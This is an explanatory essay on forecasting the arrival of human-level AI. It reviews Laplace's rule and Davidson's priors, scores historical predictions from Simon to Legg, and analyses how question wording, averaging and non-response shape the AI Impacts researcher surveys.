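The history of AI is evidence against a hazard as high as 4% a year. Researchers usually date the start of the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If the hazard had been 4% a year ever since, the chance of reaching 2026 without success would have been only about 6%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 50%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about eight to one.

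The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for learning about an unknown rate in this way. His rule of succession starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates after each success or failure. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of no success in the next *m* years is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

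This equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1, so after 70 years of failure the median wait is another 71 years, until 2097. Each further year of failure makes the wait one year longer and the predicted date two years later. Someone who had followed the rule since 1956 would have predicted a wait of "fifteen to twenty years" only between 1970 and 1975.

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied Laplace's rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. After 64 years of failure by 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson thought this was too high. Before any research begins, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Those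 early figures also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If each lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction so that the forecast doesn't depend on how time is divided. After *n* years without success, the corrected rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) of success in the next *m* years. The median wait is then *n* years, so after seventy years of failure it is seventy more, almost the same as without the correction.

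Davidson replaced Laplace's starting assumptions with better-informed ones. A forecaster using his framework has to choose when serious work began and what counts as an attempt, which could be a calendar year or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power. The forecaster also sets the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability, and how quickly failures lower the chance for later attempts. Under his preferred setting, if the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance for the next attempt after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*).

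The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson chose it by considering comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He favoured a value between 1/1000 and 1/100 when each trial is a calendar year, and thought anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify. A hazard of 4% is 1/25, twice that limit.

With a central value of 1/300, the 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon. Within this framework, a forecaster who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

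Counting calendar years gave him a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in research effort gave 8%, and growth in computing power gave 15%, because he expected both to increase quickly. After combining these approaches and allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. A constant 4% chance each year from 2020 would give 48% by 2036.

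A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post explaining the method, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson acknowledges that research isn't really a series of separate attempts, but argues that his results depend on the chosen inputs and not on that assumption. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two models' chances of success on the next attempt were within a factor of two of each other.

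The bigger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to human ability and how fast it is improving. He meant the result as a starting point that such evidence could change. So a forecaster in 2026 can still defend a lead time of 17 years or less, but must do so with evidence of what AI systems can do and how they are progressing.

That evidence could also keep a lead time constant. Under Laplace's rule, a year of failure moves the median date two years later. If progress during that year justifies moving the date one year earlier, the date ends up one year later and the lead time stays the same. But it would be a coincidence for the two effects to balance every year for decades.

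### Plotting the dates

Plotting each predicted date against the date the prediction was made shows how forecasts shift over time. A slope of 1 means the predicted date recedes by a year every year, as in the saying that AI is always twenty years away. A slope of 0 means the predicted date stays the same, and a negative slope means it gets earlier with successive forecasts. The table shows the median dates that different rules would have produced.

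| Forecasting rule | Median date given in 1976 | Given in 2001 | Given in 2026 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 0 |
| Constant hazard of 4% a year | 1993 | 2018 | 2043 | 1 |
| Laplace's rule, starting in 1956 | 1997 | 2047 | 2097 | 2 |

Muehlhauser estimated by eye, from a chart in which Grace had combined individual predictions with surveys, that the median forecast had slipped by "about one year per calendar year". If it had slipped by exactly that much, lead times would show no trend, and their correlation with the date of prediction would be zero. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which fits his estimate. However, a correlation doesn't measure how steep a trend is, and this one rests mostly on recent predictions.

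The slope has not stayed at 1. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a median date for HLMI 13 years earlier than the one from a year before. Neither a habit of saying "twenty years" nor a constant hazard would produce a change like that. The respondents must have been reacting to something, whether progress in AI or other people's excitement about it.

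We can't tell what caused a slope of 1 from the slope alone. Forecasters could produce it by protecting their reputations, falling back on a default guess, or reasoning from a constant hazard. It can even appear when nobody changes their mind. Suppose one new forecaster starts work each decade, names a date twenty years ahead and never revises it. A chart of those first predictions would have a slope of 1, although each forecaster's own slope is 0. Kurzweil has similarly kept to one date, repeatedly predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

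Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts on Grace's chart came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A line through those points therefore mostly compares different groups at different times. To find out whether forecasters push their dates back, someone would have to ask the same people the same question every few years. Muehlhauser recommended something similar in 2016, when he proposed repeating a survey of the most-cited AI scientists every three to five years with a larger sample and a better response rate.

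## How did the old predictions turn out?

None of the well-known predictions that put human-level AI before 2010 came true. This is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than it seems, because some of the famous quotations are more modest than people remember, one may be invented, and until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only by being too early.

The table lists predictions made before 2012 that gave a date. Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), and the entries from 1957 to 1970 are based on his quotations.

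| Forecaster and year | Predicted event | Date | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | Computer passes for human 30% of the time | 2000 | 50 years | Failed |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 10 years | Failed (happened in 1997) |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | "Really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | 13–30 years | Failed |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | 20 years | Failed |
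| I. J. Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 years | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | 35 years | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation | About 25–30 years | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 14–34 years | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 years | Open |
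| Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 27 years | Open |
| Hans Moravec, 2009 | $1,000 computer matches the brain's processing power | 2029–2039 | 20–30 years | Open |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | About 2028 | 17 years | Open |

### Dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a lecture in 1957 that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. In it, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. He also predicted that machines would handle the full range of problems that people do "in a visible future", but gave no date. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) remarks on how much change these very well-informed authors expected in about a decade.

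Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People often date it to his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines outperform them at every job, because it can be more economical to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. So Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980, but he didn't predict that they would do all of it more cheaply than people, as HLMI requires.

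His economic forecast in the same essay, about how people and machines would divide work, did better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) found that it had held up remarkably well.

I. J. Good published several predicted dates, changing his mind over time. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". This estimate assumed that someone would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought was just "odds on". If he meant a 60% chance, his forecast implied about a 30% chance that the brain would exist by 1979.

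In 1962, Good forecast an intelligence explosion in 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a machine with the potential of a human baby would mostly take more money, and people could then educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. His central date had moved 16 years in 8 years, which is the rate that Laplace's rule produces. The two forecasts are for slightly different events, but Good expected one to lead quickly to the other. His lead time grew from 16 years to 24, so he clearly wasn't repeating a fixed one.

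Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then, and machines had not done so by his death in 2016, but the word "may" makes the statement hard to call false. In 1967 he made a bolder prediction with a deadline of a "generation", and it failed on any ordinary reading of that word.

### Quotations that are hard to score

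The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely manage straight corridors, could explore the moon by itself for months. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also wrote that other researchers commonly said such a machine would take 15 years, but there is no reason to trust this more than the rest of the article.

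People also exaggerate what the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop promised. In his 2012 talk, Armstrong said they were basically predicting human-level AI, or something close to it, from a few months' work. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was more modest. The organisers wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if ten carefully chosen scientists worked on it together for a summer.

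The ten scientists never worked together as planned. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), John McCarthy recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money he had asked for, that some invitees didn't come, and that most of the others made short visits that didn't all overlap. He remembered "no real joint work", so the workshop didn't meet the condition the prediction depended on. Even so, McCarthy had privately hoped for more, and fifty years after the workshop he said it had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than its organisers had thought.

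The proposal also contains an early prediction, with no date attached, that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things best described as improving itself.

By 1977 McCarthy was predicting that AI would take five to 500 years, a range too wide for anyone to prove wrong in his lifetime. He said it needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had given an almost equally wide range in 1960. He wrote that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years before machines could do much important thinking alone, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

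Forecasts on other subjects have been vague too. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many forecasts in past long-range exercises were too imprecise to judge, and that few forecasters had said how confident they were.

### Dates still to come

Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and the second is four years away. He based this forecast on trends in computer hardware. MIRI notes that when he reprinted the essay in 2003, he admitted that powerful enough machines might exist before anyone had the software to make them intelligent.

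Vinge, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made their forecasts over a span of 18 years, but Vinge's latest date and the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave all fall between 2028 and 2030. If each had simply said "twenty years", their dates would have been spread over 18 years. The closeness of their dates fits the suggestion that forecasters were converging on a date, but it isn't strong evidence that the date is right. Vinge and Kurzweil both extended trends in computing power, so their agreement may only reflect a shared method. Moravec's forecast concerns hardware alone and could come true without human-level AI.

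One old exchange was directly about self-improving AI. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that within one to ten decades people would build an AI smart enough to improve itself, and that it would go on to become superintelligent. Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed this but thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate. Yudkowsky's forecast can't be proved wrong until 2109. Aaronson's can't be confirmed in the lifetime of anyone now living, though an early arrival would refute it.

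### The sceptics' record

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on AI, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that compared the field to alchemy. He described a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

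Dreyfus went wrong when he extended the argument to digital computers in general. He suggested that the limit of their abilities "may be near" and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that digital computers went on to beat everyone at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most texts understandably. In his talk, Armstrong said that Dreyfus's claim about ambiguity becomes reasonable and true if you add "using 1965 AI approaches".

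Another critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. He didn't name a date either, but computers can now translate.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, did better than the optimists or Dreyfus. He said in 1961 that language translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components would perform a function together and no single component would have a simple job. Inventing it might take "very penetrating insights". Today's neural networks spread their work over many units in roughly this way, although they run on conventional digital chips. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs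 that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from attempts to simulate neurons.

### Were the optimists typical?

Most early AI papers don't include a forecast of how fast AI would progress. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason to write forecasts, so Simon and Minsky may be famous because they wrote theirs down.

The early predictions didn't convince everyone at the time. On a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do far more. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Shannon told the panel about a friend's chart of computer scientists, which ranged from those who saw computers as glorified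 slide rules to those who believed machines were already close to thinking.

In 1973, Donald Michie published the only survey from the period. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. (AI Impacts lists 63 respondents.) About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters expected it to take longer than Simon had.

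Of these experts, 59% chose one of the two shorter timelines, both of which turned out to be too early. MIRI was therefore generous when it wrote in 2013 that the experts would have done "pretty well" if AI didn't arrive by 2023. It based this on the most common answer, "more than 50 years", which is very easy to get right because it covers both 51 years and several thousand. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't tell whether those who were wrong had been sure.

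The survey shows that the public optimists weren't typical in 1972, but it is weak evidence about 1960, because researchers had already had several disappointments by 1972. In 1966, for example, an official committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the US government stopped paying for the research. When Muehlhauser looked for more AI scientists who had been cautious in the early years, he found none besides Shannon. He guesses that if he had been alive then and had studied the subject for under 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce.

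The search behind the MIRI database found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on comparing computing power with the brain. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated expectations would end badly again.

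### What the better predictions had in common

Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous cases and concluded that predictions based on an explicit model do better than those based on expert judgement. Their best evidence is Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described the world of 2009 in detail. They split the description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to work through them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers couldn't classify 11%.

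Armstrong and colleagues found Kurzweil's 42% impressive because many of his statements were specific, such as one about harvesting idle computers on the internet to create a virtual supercomputer. However, they had no rival forecaster to compare him with. They credit his model, which extended exponential trends in computing, more than his judgement. Assessments he commissioned himself scored him much higher, at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, so he doesn't seem to learn much from his mistakes. His success with computer technology up to 2009 is also weak evidence for his date for human-level AI, which also depends on the assumption that enough computing power will produce it.

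One way to test a trend that has no accepted explanation is to ask whether it would have held if history had gone differently. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test because it is hard to imagine a technological society in which computers didn't keep improving quickly. Kurzweil's broader "Law of Accelerating Returns" fails. It covers biological evolution as well as technology, and a few more meteor strikes or a worse Black Death could have changed its timetable completely.

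None of this would have helped much in 1965. The Dartmouth organisers were the leading experts, had built working machines and had divided their problem into parts, while Dreyfus was an outsider who insulted the field. Armstrong and colleagues say that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable, yet Dreyfus turned out to be closer to the truth. The organisers' mistake was natural, because computers could already do mathematics that only very able people could do, and understanding ordinary English seemed like it should be easier.

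A reader of Armstrong's forum post about the paper objected that Dreyfus had probably been included because he turned out to be partly right. The reply was that the Dartmouth prediction is also famous and was very wrong, so hindsight needn't favour either side. But the paper's five cases are all famous, so they can't show how often outsiders beat experts. Overconfidence was the only fault the paper found in every forecaster it studied, including the sceptics.

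### How much does a failure tell us?

Suppose one forecaster believes that human-level AI has a constant 4% chance of arriving each year, and another believes the chance is 1%. After *t* years without it, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of

e^(−0.01*t*) / e^(−0.04*t*) = e^(0.03*t*)

Ten years without the predicted event is only weak evidence for the cautious forecaster. The factor is 1.35, so someone who began by trusting both forecasters equally should now put 57% on the cautious one, which is too little to justify ignoring the other. After sixty years the factor is about 6, and trust in the cautious forecaster should reach 86%.

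A failed prediction counts more against a forecaster who was more confident. Simon didn't give a probability for his twenty-year forecast, but suppose he meant 90% and a doubter would have said 10%. Simon would then have put the chance of no success by 1980 at 10% and the doubter at 90%, so the failure favours the doubter by nine to one. Good said only "more probable than not" in 1965. If he meant 60% and a doubter would have said 20%, their chances of failure were 40% and 80%, and the failure favours the doubter by only two to one.

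A long list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. If ten people in 1960 had all predicted AI by 1980, a single fact, that AI had not arrived by then, would have made all ten wrong, so their failures would be closer to one observation than to ten.

"They were wrong before" is therefore a good objection to anyone who relies on the authority of experts or assumes that the chance has been 4% a year since 1956. It is a weaker objection to someone who thinks the chance was low for decades and rose to 4% in 2020 because AI systems had improved. The six years of failure since then favour an estimate of 1% a year over 4% by a factor of only 1.2. That person still has to show that the improvement matters, since Simon and Minsky also thought that recent progress had changed the odds.

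The record of failures is also lopsided, however good the forecasters were, because until an event happens, only forecasts that put it too early can fail. In chess, the computer won in 1997, earlier than most people in Levy's 1989 survey had predicted. But at the end of 1995, the only predicted dates that had passed were the 13 that were too early, so an observer could have concluded that people in computer chess were always too optimistic.

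## What do AI researchers say, and why does the wording matter so much?

Surveys avoid one weakness of the old predictions because the people who run them choose whom to ask, so researchers with unremarkable views count as much as those who publish startling ones. In the latest large survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of being possible by 2042. This was the first round of the series to put the date within twenty years. But the combined forecast for full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same event, was 2098.

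### From 45 years to 18

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report on a survey that they ran in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2014. They used the name HLMI for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked when the chance that HLMI exists would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31%) answered. The median answer was around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance, about 27 to 38 years after the survey, and 2075 for a 90% chance.

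In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, drawn from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. He also thought that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. In another poll he describes, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, many of them famous in the field, when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied in 2016, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

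Most of that result is compatible with Müller and Bostrom's, despite the apparent conflict. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant any time after 2041, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have picked the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Superintelligence is also a harder milestone than a machine that matches typical workers.

AI Impacts has run its survey four times with almost identical questions, which makes it the best record of how researchers' views have changed. Its definition of HLMI is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also selects experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. The first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before.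 In 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool to six conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the results of the fourth round, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026.

| Year of survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Lead time | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
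| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Sources differ by a year on the second round's forecast. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a wait of 37 years, which means 2059, and Portfolio uses that date. Grace and colleagues give 2060. For 2024, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

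Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for HLMI stayed close to 2060, so the lead time shrank by about a year for each year that passed instead of remaining at a constant "twenty years". The date then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, and another five years earlier in the 14 months after that. If researchers now say "fifteen to twenty years", they reached that estimate by revising a much later forecast, and nothing in the series suggests that they will keep giving it.

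The wider pool doesn't explain the drop in 2023, because respondents from the four new venues answered similarly to those from the original two. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who were free to name a year, and found that chance would very rarely produce such a difference (*p* = 0.0001).

Researchers mainly revised the distant part of the forecast. The date by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date moved 13 years earlier. Their forecasts for specific tasks also changed little. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. A task that was eight years away in the 2022 forecast would have moved about two years earlier if the expected wait had shrunk in the same proportion as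 the wait for HLMI. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed researchers' general sense of where the field was heading more than their views on particular tasks.

The shift isn't uniform over longer periods either. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for the final goal moved earlier, but by 2022 and 2023 their forecasts for 15 of 18 smaller milestones had moved later. It is hard to explain both changes with one consistent model of AI progress.

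### Every task or every job

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Their combined forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years.

In every round, the forecast for full automation of labour has been later than the one for HLMI, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is strange, because full automation should if anything come first, or else very shortly after HLMI. Once HLMI exists, a machine can do every task in a plumber's working day better and more cheaply than the plumber, so it is hard to see what would stop it from doing the job. The same goes for every other occupation.

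Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question began with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which removes one reason to expect delay. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too.

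The second difference seems more likely to matter. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work, and then tried to think of a job even harder to automate, has a specific obstacle in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may think of AI getting better in general. Fear of wars and other disruptions would have to be enormous to explain a 69-year gap, but a single occupation that is hard to automate could push the date back by decades.

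This doesn't settle which answer deserves more trust. The question about jobs makes people think through details, which usually helps. But it also draws their attention to the hardest case just before they answer. Some respondents may also consider whether society would let machines do a job, rather than whether machines could do it, although the instructions tell them not to. No respondent answered both questions, so AI Impacts can't ask anyone to explain a contradiction between their answers.

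A third set of answers falls nearer to the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen 35% of the distance covered in ten years would, at the same pace, need another 10 × 65/35 ≈ 19 years. The median projection in 2023 was also 19 years. Grace and colleagues note that this is close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly, and far from the 93 years for full automation. The projection assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% thought it had been slower.

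Still, HLMI requires machines to succeed at every task, so it can't arrive before they succeed in the slowest area. If a typical area needs 19 years, the slowest could need much longer. We therefore can't tell from the projection whether 24 years is about right or far too short.

AI researchers' forecasts depend more on which question they are asked than on whether they were asked in 2016 or 2024. The HLMI date moved by 19 years over that period, while switching to the question about jobs moves it by at least 56. Researchers' forecasts fall within fifteen to twenty years only on the HLMI question, which reporters nearly always quote.

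### Asking for a year or a probability

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the years in which the probability of HLMI would reach set levels, and the other half estimated the probability of HLMI by set years. Both groups were describing the same kind of curve, which relates the probability of HLMI to the year.

In 2023, researchers who were asked to name years put the even chance 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The first group was therefore already giving a "fifteen-to-twenty-year" forecast. The published figure of 24 years combines both groups' answers. Grace and colleagues also found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

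AI Impacts calculated the figure of 34 years from the second group's probabilities. Nobody in that group gave the number themselves, and it falls in the wide gap between 20 and 40, two of the years listed on the form.

The effect may arise partly because each form of the question hints at an answer. Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that the surveyors expect it to do so eventually, and a respondent may feel silly answering 500 years. A respondent asked for the chance of something extraordinary within ten years can comfortably answer 2%. The surveys show that the effect exists, but not which form better reflects what researchers believe, or whether most of them have a settled belief.

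The effect complicates comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only the question form that asks for years, which tends to produce earlier dates, so their 27 to 38 years are best compared with the 17 years from the 2023 survey rather than the published 24. The wait researchers expect seems to have fallen by more than a third, and perhaps by more than half, in about a decade, even though AI Impacts asked about a harder milestone. The two samples differ too much for a more exact figure.

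A change in forecasts is more believable when it shows up in both forms of the question. In 2023, even the longer of the two forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years. AI Impacts hadn't changed the wording, so wording can't explain the drop.

### How three answers become a date

AI Impacts computes the dates in the table in two steps, so they are not the answers of a typical researcher. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each step requires judgement.

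First, AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a smooth curve that gives the chance of HLMI by any year. It uses the gamma distribution, under which the chance that the event has happened by *t* years from now is

*F*(*t*) = 1/(Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*) × ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

*k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches or squeezes it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. When *k* = 1, the hazard is constant. Because only *k* and *θ* can vary, the curve usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers, only close to them.

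AI Impacts' formula also treats every respondent as certain that HLMI will be possible some day, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. A researcher who gives it a 10% chance in 10 years, 15% in 20 and 18% in 40 may well think it will probably never happen, but the fitted curve represents them as expecting it very late. A quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll chose "never" for superintelligence, so such researchers may not be rare.

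In the second step, AI Impacts averages the curves by computing the mean of everyone's chance of HLMI by each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers each assume a constant hazard, and their median lead times are 10, 20 and 100 years. The first thinks HLMI has about an 80% chance of arriving within 23 years, the second 55% and the third 15%. The mean of these probabilities is 50%, so the combined lead time is 23 years. If the third researcher's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the combined lead time would rise only to 28 years, while the average of the three medians would rise from 43 years to 343.

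Averaging curves therefore keeps a few extreme answers from moving the 50% date very far, but it doesn't protect the late end of the forecast. In the example, the date when the combined chance reaches 90% moves from about 175 years away to about 1,740. The 50% date is the most reliable number these surveys produce. Statements about when researchers are nearly sure of HLMI depend heavily on a minority of respondents and on the shape of the gamma curve centuries from now.

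The combined curve also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of the individual curves behind the average, and these differ greatly. The band of uncertainty around the average shows only how precisely the surveyors know that average. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, so the narrowing isn't evidence of growing agreement.

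Some of the disagreement is related to where researchers studied. In every survey round up to 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the first group forecast it in 30 years and the second in 74. Both groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so differences in what they know about AI are unlikely to explain a 44-year gap.

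### Who replies

In the 2023 survey, 85% of the researchers with working email addresses did not reply, and in 2024 about 90% did not, so the results could differ a lot from what the whole group would have said. For example, if the 15% who replied in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the rest would have given it 30%, the average for the whole group would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%, and it would not reach 50% until much later.

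AI Impacts tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they replied. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered everyone $50, based on a pilot that offered payment to one group and not to another. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and that 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it, so few people can have quit because of the questions. The 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26% but would predict about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

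AI Impacts also looked up details about people who had not replied. Compared with researchers in general, women were about two-thirds as likely to take part, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. This last group expects HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would have made the forecast date earlier.

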